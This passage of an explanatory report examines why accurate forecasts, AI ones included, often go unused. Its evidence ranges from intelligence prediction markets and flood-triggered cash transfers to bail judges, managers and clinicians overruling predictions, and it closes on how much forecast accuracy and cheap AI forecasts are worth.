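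Canada is a clearer example of lost authority. Its government has run the Global Public Health Intelligence Network since 1997. The network's analysts scan the world's news with an automated tool and send alerts about unusual outbreaks to about 970 subscribers, more than half of them abroad. The Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that the network issued 21 to 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018. In 2018 the public health agency began requiring a senior manager's approval for each alert. The network issued one alert in 2019 and one in 2020, and neither was about the coronavirus.

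The network included a link to a news article about Wuhan in its daily report of 31 December, which went only to officials in Canada. The agency argued that this was warning enough and that others had already spread the news. No manager blocked an alert, because the analysts had not proposed one. But the sharp fall in alerts suggests that the new rule discouraged analysts from proposing them. The agency's plan also called for an assessment of pandemic risk, but staff used a method that could not measure it, and they rated the threat as low until 16 March, when Canada had 401 confirmed cases.

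### Forecasting platforms inside governments

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts. One person close to the project thought that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports, or at best one report for every 9,500 forecasts. These figures come from *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022).

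The market seems to have been accurate. Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared it with the agencies' written reports, which rarely give probabilities. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports first made their own forecasts, then read each report and estimated the probability it implied. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. Their estimates also closely followed their own forecasts, so the estimates may have reflected the analysts' opinions as much as the reports. This objection weakens the case for the market, but it also shows how hard it is to check the accuracy of a report that gives no probabilities.

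The market lost its funding in 2020, but not because of doubts about its accuracy. The research agency that built it, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), needed another body to take it over. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for senior officials, took it over for a time and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside their mandate to develop new methods. IARPA had also paid for the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters and was more accurate than the market. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use such forecasts in a finished report.

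Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts who knew these projects and sorted their answers into categories that could overlap. Bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having no career reason to use the forecasts, came up in 60% of the answers. A lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or the forecasts' lack of explanation.

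These percentages are rough because the main question asked how to make such projects permanent, and the researchers inferred the obstacles from the remedies people suggested. Most interviewees also had ties to forecasting projects. Still, few of them thought unexplained forecasts had been the problem, whereas developers often promise that AI forecasters will succeed where crowds failed because they explain their reasoning.

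Britain's platform, Cosmic Bazaar, has also closed. The office that oversees standards of analysis across British intelligence ran it, and the platform's work may resume at a think tank, the International Institute for Strategic Studies, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies*. Ingber also describes Glimt, a Swedish site where the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials. The head of the company that supplied the US market's software says that Ukraine uses the answers in some of its analysis of public information. If so, it is probably because Ukrainian officials chose the questions. As another remedy, Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggested making probabilities part of the standard methods that intelligence analysts must follow.

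A probability may not reach a minister, according to a former British Treasury adviser who led the department's economic response to the war in Ukraine. Senior colleagues and the minister's private office must clear the advice that officials draft, and one of them will probably send back a draft with a bare percentage as too technical. If the percentage stays in, the minister may not know what to do with it. Some of the ministers this adviser worked for could not read a graph properly.

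The adviser, who now runs a forecasting organisation, thinks forecasters care too much about small gains in accuracy. In the adviser's view, probabilities are most useful when they show that two people in the same meeting are 40 percentage points apart, because both then have to explain themselves. The adviser also says officials often don't know which events to worry about. People who built AI forecasting tools for government told the adviser that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities. This is one person's experience, and the adviser sells training in these skills. But it fits the interviews in Washington, where a lack of interest in probabilities was among the obstacles people raised most often.

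### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 a former top-ranked trader on the forecasting site Manifold argued that donors should stop paying for forecasting. Most of this money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The trader estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting platforms, tournaments and research. Other causes it supports have produced results, such as the roughly 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity, but the trader could find no comparable case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. The trader also argued that if forecasts were that useful, buyers would be paying teams of forecasters to answer important questions, whereas donors were paying for more platforms.

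The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that its work had influenced AI companies' safety policies, senior US national security officials and government research agencies, but that most of the details were confidential. The public examples are more modest. One of the institute's tournaments partly inspired a programme of grants for better AI benchmarks, and government reports and newspapers cite its research. The head compared the institute with think tanks, whose influence is also hard to measure, and conceded having hoped for far more impact by now.

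The institute's confidential evidence may be true, and it says it has shown details to its funders, but outsiders can't check whether a forecast changed a decision or merely supported one that officials had already made. Another researcher in the debate knew of no completed randomised trial of whether forecasts improve organisations' decisions, although one was under way. The trader is right that the public evidence is thin, at least until such trials have results.

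The trader sees people ignoring forecasts as a sign that the forecasts are not worth much. The supplier of the US market's software blames the customers. Its founder says that more than 150 companies, agencies and think tanks have used its products, and none cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. Those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part, or because managers ignored accurate forecasts that would have forced them to admit a mistake or give up control. A supplier has an obvious reason to say this. Still, the Somali famine shows that people can ignore an extremely valuable forecast, so disuse alone does not prove that a forecast is worthless.

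Both sides' arguments imply that more accurate forecasts will not solve the problem. AI forecasters make good probabilities much cheaper, which helps people who already want them but not officials who have no reason to ask for them.

Coefficient Giving, a large funder in this field, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The closure is only a partial victory for the trader, because the foundation still makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, including one on AI.

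### Organisations that use forecasts

Weather and climate forecasts have been reaching decision-makers for much longer than AI forecasts have. *Barriers and enablers to the use of seasonal climate forecasts amongst organisations* (Bruno Soares and Dessai, 2016) reports on 75 interviews with people at European organisations, held between June 2013 and June 2014. Seasonal forecasts estimate whether the coming months will be warmer, colder, wetter or drier than usual. Fifty of the organisations did not use them. The most common reason was that they thought the forecasts were unreliable (14 organisations), followed by irrelevance to their work (10) and not knowing what was available (7).

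Many of those who ignored the forecasts were probably right to do so, because seasonal forecasts are much less accurate in Europe than in the tropics. The complaint that the forecasts were irrelevant is closer to a missing mandate, because some of these organisations were not responsible for any activity that the forecasts could have changed. One organisation planned its work about 18 months ahead, so it had no use for a forecast that arrived two months ahead.

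Most of the 25 users had built relationships with the forecasters, and many had staff who could interpret the data. Nine, mainly government bodies, received forecasts from national weather services, often under standing agreements, to help them plan public services. Even so, none of the 25 had made the forecasts a formal part of any routine, and they treated them as background information. The situation across Europe is probably worse, since about half of those interviewed belonged to organisations already involved in a project to make the forecasts more useful.

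*Barriers of using climate and weather forecasts in drought planning* recommends giving the directors of Kenya's county weather services a stronger mandate. That advice fits two recent cases in which AI forecasts reached users, because in both a public body already had the job of forecasting or advising.

In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent text messages to about 38 million farmers with AI forecasts of when the monsoon rains would reach them, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined Google's NeuralGCM model with one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The monsoon stalled for about three weeks on its way north, a pause the forecasts had predicted. In telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of farmers said they had changed their planting plans, for example by sowing at a different time.

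A randomised trial supports the farmers' own reports to a government survey, which are weak evidence. For *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina, Kelley and colleagues (2024) gave monsoon forecasts to farmers in some villages in Telangana, India. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted about a fifth less land. Those who received good news spent more on seed and other supplies.

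The Indian programme avoided most of the obstacles that defeated the intelligence market. The ministry was already responsible for advising farmers and had their phone numbers. Each farmer would bear the loss if the crop failed and had full authority over the field, so nobody had to persuade a superior.

The US National Hurricane Center began using a hurricane model from Google DeepMind in 2025. The centre's forecasters are responsible for the official forecast and already weighed several computer models, so the AI became one more model to consult. In October 2025 the forecaster on duty, Philippe Papin, relied partly on DeepMind's model when he predicted that Tropical Storm Melissa would become a category 4 hurricane within a day. It did, and it later struck Jamaica as a category 5 hurricane, the highest level.

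DeepMind's model needed no mandate of its own, because the public and emergency managers already trusted the hurricane centre's forecasts and acted on them. Hurricanes are also frequent enough to test a model within a season or two. A language model that forecasts wars or epidemics has no equivalent of the hurricane centre. The nearest thing is an intelligence agency, and one that tried a similar tool did not keep it.

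### Money that a forecast releases

Where nobody has a duty to act on a forecast, governments and aid agencies can create one in advance, as Seal and Bailey suggested after the Somali famine. Agencies agree on a plan, and a donor sets aside money for it. When the forecast crosses a fixed threshold, the donor releases the money and the agencies carry out the plan. Nobody has to decide during the crisis whether the warning is convincing enough, and officials who would fear blame for acting on an uncertain forecast can point to the rule.

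In July 2020 the UN used such a scheme on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh. Agencies were to start preparing when a forecast showed more than a 50% chance of a severe flood about ten days ahead. They could send out aid only after a second forecast, about five days ahead, confirmed the danger. The World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of roughly 23,000 households, most of them before the water reached its peak.

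*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that had not received the money. Those with the cash were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions. The researchers did not choose the recipients at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The study also compared cash only with no cash, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood instead of after it.

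Any threshold below certainty will produce false alarms. If payments go out whenever a well-calibrated forecast reaches 50%, up to half of them may go to places that do not flood. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the response costs and what it prevents. False alarms do less harm when the response is cash, because a poor family can still use $53 if the river stays low. An unnecessary evacuation costs more and may make people less willing to leave next time.

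A fixed trigger takes the decision to act away from reluctant officials, but also from officials who can see that the forecast is wrong. Malawi bought drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays governments when its computer model estimates that enough people have been affected. In 2016 the model's estimate was about 20,000, and the agency at first paid nothing, while the government and its partners estimated that 6.5 million people needed food. The model was set up for a slower-maturing maize than most farmers had planted. The agency corrected this and agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money reached Malawi only in early 2017, long after the failed harvest.

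A funding trigger would not have been enough in Somalia. Seal and Bailey list five conditions for a timely response: agencies must be present, have access to the people at risk, have enough money, be able to deliver aid at scale, and be safe from prosecution. A trigger supplies only the money. Al-Shabaab would still have banned the World Food Programme, and other agencies would still have feared prosecution under US law. But some of the groups that al-Shabaab allowed in, such as the International Committee of the Red Cross, could have used the money months earlier.

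AI forecasters could extend these schemes to dangers that weather models don't cover, such as conflict or a collapse in food supplies. Setting the threshold would be the hard part. Engineers can run a flood model on decades of past weather to see how often each threshold would have raised a false alarm, but they can't test a language model that way because its training data may include how past wars and famines turned out. A donor would have to commit to a model and the wording of the question in advance, then start with small payments while a record of live forecasts built up.

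## When people with authority overrule accurate predictions

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts the judge also sees a computer's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence. The judge has the authority to act on this estimate and needs no money to do so. Judges still often overrule it, as doctors, recruiters and sales managers do with the predictions they receive.

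A judge who overrides a prediction may be making a mistake. But the judge may have information the model lacks, for instance that the defendant's sister has offered him a room near the court, or an aim the model doesn't measure, such as keeping a teenager out of jail. Requiring people to follow the predictions would improve decisions if most overrides are mistakes, but make them worse if most reflect knowledge or legitimate aims.

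### Judges and risk scores

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), the best-known study of bail, predates modern language models. It trained a model on the records of people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model ranked as riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation, releasing defendants starting with those at lowest predicted risk cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing failures to appear.

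These figures are hard to establish because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he seemed about to flee. If researchers assume he would have behaved like other men with clean records, they will count a good decision as a mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones, since the courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of those fail to appear. Strict judges release 80, and 12 fail to appear. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90 and remove the ten the model ranks as riskiest. If six of those ten fail to appear, then nine of the remaining 80 do, compared with 12 of the strict judges' 80. Every outcome is known because the lenient judges released all 90. However, the method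 can only test a model that jails more people than lenient judges do. To estimate the effect of releasing people judges had jailed, the researchers had to infer the missing outcomes from those of similar defendants who were released.

The model's ranking could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. So a wish to prevent violent crime or treat racial groups equally does not explain the judges' choices, although other aims might.

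Ashesh Rambachan studied the same city's courts more cautiously, looking for decisions that no consistent aim could explain. Suppose a judge releases one group of defendants, 40% of whom fail to appear, and jails another group, at most 25% of whom would have failed to appear if released. No single threshold for acceptable risk justifies both choices, unless the judge has a reason to treat the groups differently. Courthouse News reports his estimate that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic prediction mistakes. This is a minimum because the test assumes a judge is competent unless the data rule it out.

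*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could see a risk score and overrule it. It compared each judge's results with what the score would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who overrules the score only because she prefers to release more people will do exactly as well as the score in this comparison. A judge will do better or worse than the score only if she predicts misconduct better or worse than it does.

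This comparison also needs the missing outcomes, which the researchers estimated by extending a trend. Suppose that among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 70% see misconduct in 10% of cases, those who release 80% see 11%, and those who release 90% see 12%. Extending the trend gives an estimate of 13% if judges released everyone in the group. Other ways of extending the trend gave similar results.

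Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The successful judges probably used relevant facts that were not in the file, since they overruled the score about as often as the others, for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also paid too much attention to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

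Angelova and colleagues can treat worse results as errors because the law in that city lets bail judges consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have other aims too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that age, race, employment and marital status predicted when judges departed from a risk score. Young offenders reoffend more often, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who overrules a high score for a 19-year-old may agree with the prediction and still think prison is wrong. The influence of race is harder to defend, and shows that a legitimate power to depart from a score can let prejudice in.

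A recommendation can also change decisions without telling the judge anything new about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares Kentucky bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This fits the idea that recommendations change how much blame a judge risks, because a judge who followed one can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. An AI forecaster's probability offers less protection on its own than when an institution has attached a recommended action to each range of probabilities.

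### Managers and a hiring test

A recruiter's aims are easier to measure than a judge's. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for jobs similar to data entry and call-centre work. A computer rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), but managers could still hire whomever they liked. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because half of new workers left within 99 days and training took up the first several weeks.

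Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one was not hired. The test provided useful information. At locations with an average rate of exceptions, workers hired after its introduction stayed about 26% longer. But managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed about 6% less time, even compared with managers at the same location choosing from similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better, those who made more of them should have hired workers who stayed at least as long.

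The researchers also compared workers hired as exceptions with applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and yellows hired ahead of them was only 4% and could have been due to chance.

Managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, which is evidence against the idea that they accepted shorter stays in return for higher productivity. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for only about a quarter of the workers, though. A bigger weakness is that they could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined looks like one who ignored the test. The result held when they kept only cases with at least as many green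 applicants as vacancies, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it.

The averages don't show that every exception was wrong, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that private judgment may matter more in skilled jobs or those involving teamwork. The workers they studied did a single task alone, the kind of job where a test should work best.

### Doctors and AI advice

Doctors routinely know things that a model has not seen. Angelova and colleagues cite Amy Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. They also cite Jason Abaluck and others, who found that many doctors' departures from the guidelines for a heart condition were no better than random.

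An experiment can separate the two explanations more cleanly than court records because researchers control what each doctor sees. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Some X-rays came with an AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

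Radiologists had valuable information that the AI lacked, since clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the correct answer. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient was healthy and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI gives a reading that is four times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. If that reading were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%. But the radiologist has already noticed most of what the AI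 detected, so the reading should raise the odds only to 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the AI only half its weight on a logarithmic scale will multiply the odds by 2, the square root of 4, and arrive at 33%. If treatment is worthwhile above 30%, the AI has turned a correct decision into a wrong one, even though the radiologist gave it too little weight. The harm comes from counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone could never cause this, because the radiologist would move in the right direction but not far enough.

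One radiology study concludes that either the radiologist or the AI should decide each case alone, with few exceptions. This advice holds only if radiologists don't learn to combine the evidence better. Accuracy in the study means agreement with five senior specialists, since most chest conditions have no definitive test.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a language-model tool during in-person visits at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool assesses a patient's present condition instead of forecasting events, but clinicians are just as free to ignore it. Clinicians had to open an early version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The new version ran on GPT-4o, a model far behind those of late 2026. It checked every visit in the background and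 interrupted the clinician with a red alert only for serious problems.

Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by independent doctors who read the records. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use the tool. The share of visits in which the tool first raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians were learning from the alerts. Patients whose clinicians had the tool were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

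A randomised trial at the same chain, published in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, gave a less favourable result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this was not statistically significant.

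Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 195 cases of full compliance, the reviewers would still have considered 521 of the 805 departures from the advice (65%) unjustified.

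This is strong evidence that clinicians often ignored good advice, though the true share of bad overrides could be lower than 65%. The reviewers did not examine the patients, and a clinician may have known that a patient could not afford a test, or had already tried a drug, without writing it down. Because so few treatments failed, ignoring the advice probably harmed only a small number of patients within two weeks.

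### Companies that redo their own forecasts

Companies have used statistical sales forecasts for decades, so their experience shows what happens when people can overrule a system for years. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems*, studied the British arm of an American drug company. In 2004 its managers used a mouse to redraw the forecasting system's trend lines until the forecasts "looked right", then changed many of them again at 17 monthly meetings, yet they believed they were relying on an advanced system. The meetings alone took about 80 hours of managers' time a month.

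When managers redrew the automatic forecasts, the typical error fell only slightly, from 14.8% to 14.5%. The 14.8% figure comes from forecasts the researchers recreated with similar software, because the company had kept no record of the originals.

The later changes were supposed to reflect market intelligence, such as news of a competitor's product. Managers' downward adjustments reduced the average error by about 20%, while their upward ones increased it by about 11%. The managers seem to have had useful information about bad news but to have been too optimistic about good news. A company that had measured this could have kept the downward changes and stopped the upward ones.

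Nobody at the company measured the effect of changing the forecasts, partly because the arrangement suited everyone. Product managers could show off their knowledge of the market and push forecasts in a convenient direction. Senior managers got numbers that appeared to come from a modern system. The software company won customers by making its forecasts easy to change, and users who had changed a forecast were less likely to blame the software when the forecast was wrong. Managers also looked for a cause behind every random movement in sales, so a forecast that ignored those movements seemed naive.

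The system lasted until 2015, when the parent company imposed the same software on all its regions. The company did this mainly to standardise, and did not compare the accuracy of different methods before choosing. Managers could no longer change the system's settings, but they could still adjust its forecasts afterwards. A manager estimated that the average error had fallen by about 7 percentage points, but no data were available to confirm this.

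This company was probably not unusual. In an earlier survey by Fildes and Goodwin, company forecasters adjusted 67% of statistical forecasts or averaged them with their own judgment. Only 44% of the forecasters said they checked whether their changes improved accuracy. Some changes had purposes other than accuracy. Operations staff may raise a forecast to avoid running out of stock, and sales staff may lower one that will become their target. Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023), in *Business forecasting methods*, found from a survey and interviews that many organisations had still not adopted systematic methods, despite major advances in forecasting.

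### What a binding rule gains and loses

In these studies, most people who overrule a good prediction make the decision worse, but some know something useful. Requiring everyone to follow the prediction would prevent the errors but also lose that knowledge. In the bail study, it would have reduced misconduct on average but prevented the best tenth of judges from improving on the score.

The case for limiting overrides grows stronger as predictions improve. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes/no decisions, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. An override helps only if the model was wrong, so a person must be right in more than half of their overrides to improve results overall. Someone who overrules at random will catch an error only one time in five, so a person must do 2.5 times better than chance to break even. If the model is right 95 times in 100, they must do ten times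 better than chance. General experience is unlikely to be enough for that, but a specific fact that the model lacked might be.

AI forecasters make it easier to use such facts. A bail score uses a fixed list of inputs that leaves out the sister's spare room, but a judge could describe the room to a language model in ordinary text and see how much the forecast changes. This would also help with the radiologists' problem of counting the same evidence twice, if the model combined the evidence better than they did. However, privacy law may prevent people from sharing what they know, and someone who wants a particular answer can keep adding favourable details until they get it.

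Organisations could record the forecast, the override and the reason for it before the outcome is known, then give more freedom to people whose overrides improve on the forecast and less to others. This would suit judges, recruiters and clinicians, who make hundreds of similar decisions a year. It would work less well for a finance minister, who may face one banking crisis in a career. It would also work less well for an official who sends aid ahead of a forecast famine, because nobody will see what would have happened without the aid.

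Aims are harder to handle than private knowledge, because data on accuracy cannot show whether a judge should be lenient with a 19-year-old. A rule could require officials to use the forecast probability but let them choose the action. A judge who spares a young defendant would then have to accept the estimated risk and explain why it is worth taking. This would make it harder to present a preference as a prediction. Officials would have a reason to resist the rule, though, because they would face more blame if the risk came true.

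## How much a better forecast improves a decision

Even an official who follows every forecast benefits from a more accurate one only if it leads them to act differently. The cost-loss rule, a standard tool for valuing weather forecasts, shows when that happens.

Suppose a fruit grower can spend $10,000 on heaters to save a $100,000 crop from frost. Running them costs $10,000 whatever the weather. Leaving them off costs, on average, $100,000 multiplied by the chance of frost. The grower should therefore run them whenever

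p > C / L

where p is the chance of frost, C the cost of protection and L the loss it prevents. Here the threshold is 10%.

If a better forecast raises the grower's estimated chance from 50% to 54%, the grower turns the heaters on either way and the correction saves nothing. If it raises the estimate from 8% to 12%, also four points, the grower turns on heaters that would have stayed off, spending $10,000 to avoid an average loss of $12,000. That correction saves $2,000 on average.

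The value of accuracy therefore depends on how many decisions lie near their thresholds. Suppose people's estimates range evenly from 0 to 100% and each is wrong by d. Correcting them changes a fraction d of the decisions. The saving in those cases ranges from nothing to d × L, so it averages half of that, and the average saving over all the decisions is

d² × L / 2

With $100,000 at stake, correcting a 4-point error saves $80 per decision, a 12-point error $720, and a 20-point error $2,000. An error of d also adds d² to the expected Brier score, so on this assumption, lowering the Brier score by 0.02, roughly Cassi's lead over market prices on ForecastBench, saves 1% of the stake.

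Real decisions have unevenly spread thresholds, the probabilities above which acting is worthwhile. Thresholds for disasters are usually low, because precautions cost much less than the disaster. A government that could prevent a $100 billion loss by spending $1 billion should act if the chance of the loss is above 1%, so it needs to know whether that chance is 0.5% or 2%.

A forecast can still help a grower who starts with a 50% chance of frost, if it distinguishes frosty nights from mild ones. Suppose it gives a 95% chance of frost on half the nights and 5% on the others, and is well calibrated. On the 5% nights the grower leaves the heaters off and loses $5,000 on average instead of spending $10,000. The savings average $2,500 a night across all nights.

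The rule also assumes that whoever pays for protection would otherwise suffer the loss. The power company would lose nothing in a flood, so no forecast, however accurate, would make opening the flood gate worthwhile for it.

### How much accuracy is left to gain

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) measured how far prediction markets improve on much simpler methods. Its model for American football used only the home teams' overall win rate (58%) and each team's wins in its last 16 games. If the home team had won 10 and the visitors 6, the model gave the home team a 58% + (62.5% − 37.5%) / 2 = 70.5% chance of winning. The model's typical error in predicting the final points difference was 13.7 points, and the Las Vegas betting market's was 13.3, only 3% smaller. For the opening-weekend takings of 97 films, a market beat a model based on cinema screens and web searches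 by 6%.

Goel and colleagues doubted that gains of a few per cent in forecast accuracy would change many political or business decisions. Such decisions are infrequent, and a bad forecast is only one of several things that can go wrong. They accepted that small gains can add up for gamblers and traders, who make the same kind of bet thousands of times.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that the same numbers look bigger against a different baseline. A model that used only the home team's advantage had a typical error of 14.5 points. Adding both teams' records cut the error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did. Alexander also argued that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams even.

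Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked games between winning and losing teams, where the market's lead was still small. Alexander was unconvinced, because forecasters do much better on world events. In sport, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while the professionals' score on Metaculus is about 0.13 better. World events are therefore easier to predict than football, partly because some questions have obvious answers, but this doesn't show that forecasts can still become more accurate, since the professionals may already have achieved most of the possible improvement.

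Alexander then estimated how well the best possible AI could forecast. He used a scale derived from Metaculus's results, on which always answering 50% scores −20, professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores 40 to 50. The table shows three analogies and what each implies for a market at 50% on an event that then happens.

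| Assumption | Best possible AI's score | Its average probability for the event |
|---|---|---|
| AI improves on the best people as much as markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% |
| AI improves on Samotsvety as much as Samotsvety improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| The best forecasters are as far from perfect as the best chess players | 85 | 62% |

The estimate assumes that the market's main traders are about as skilled as professional forecasters or Samotsvety. The gain would be larger in a market with weaker traders.

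An average gain of 4 to 12 points can come from much larger disagreements with the market. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI looks at questions that the market prices at 50%, and answers 64% on half of them and 36% on the rest. It gives the actual outcome a probability of 64% in 64% of cases and 36% in the others, for an average of about 54%. That is four points better than the market, although the AI disagreed with the market by 14 points on every question. In the same setup, a 12-point gain would require a disagreement of about 24 points.

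A decision-maker with a 50% threshold and $100,000 at stake faces an average cost of $50,000 at the market's probability, whatever they choose. With this AI's forecasts, the average falls to $43,000. The fruit grower would gain nothing, because 64% and 36% are both far above the grower's 10% threshold.

The scores behind the estimate are weakly supported, and Alexander worked some of them out roughly, with help from an AI. The chess analogy triples the gap between professionals and Samotsvety to get the gain. If Samotsvety scores 50, a figure based on its own published record, the gap is 15 points and the gain is 45. If it scores 40, which one of Alexander's reviewers thought more realistic, the gap is 5 points and the gain is 15.

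Others expect smaller improvements in forecasting. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that these events involve a lot of uncertainty that no forecaster can remove, and that people already predict them nearly as well as possible. Daniel Reeves, one of Goel's co-authors, wrote in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most forecasting questions resemble predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting in the next couple of years, though far better at most other things.

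Forecast accuracy certainly has a limit. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* uses the example of weather, where tiny differences in today's conditions can lead to quite different outcomes later. Finding where the limit lies is harder, and a plateau in human accuracy is poor evidence of it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that human accuracy at predicting protein structures levelled off at about 40% before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

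The same reply goes too far in saying that events are already proving the forecasting prediction false. The evidence so far shows AI catching up with the best people without clearly passing them. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the near-tie on Metaculus, but so would Alexander, as a stage before AI pulls ahead. He gives AI about a 70% chance of going far beyond top forecasters, and the next few seasons should help settle whether it will.

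### What cheap forecasts add

The fall in the price of good forecasts may matter more than further gains in accuracy. A forecast is worth buying if the expected saving exceeds its price. Suppose people's estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points. By the formula above, correcting them with an accurate forecast saves 2% of the stake on average. Hiring a team of superforecasters for $20,000 is then worthwhile only if more than $1 million is at stake, while an $8 AI forecast is worthwhile for any stake above $400.

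The time spent wording the question and reading the answer will usually cost the buyer more than the forecast itself. But even if the total comes to $100, the forecast is still worth buying when more than $5,000 is at stake. It could help a small importer decide whether to order stock before a possible tariff, or a clinic decide how many temporary nurses to book for the winter.

Cheap forecasts can also be used to find the decisions that lie near their thresholds. An aid agency could buy AI forecasts of hunger risk in 2,000 districts for $16,000, less than the $20,000 it would cost to hire one team to study a single district. It could then pay experts to study the 50 districts where the forecast risk is close to the level at which it would send help.

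A forecast that costs $8 makes it worth correcting the prices of small contracts that people left alone, which eases the shortage of capital a little. AI forecasters still need as much money as anyone else to move a large market or to wait ten years for a payout.

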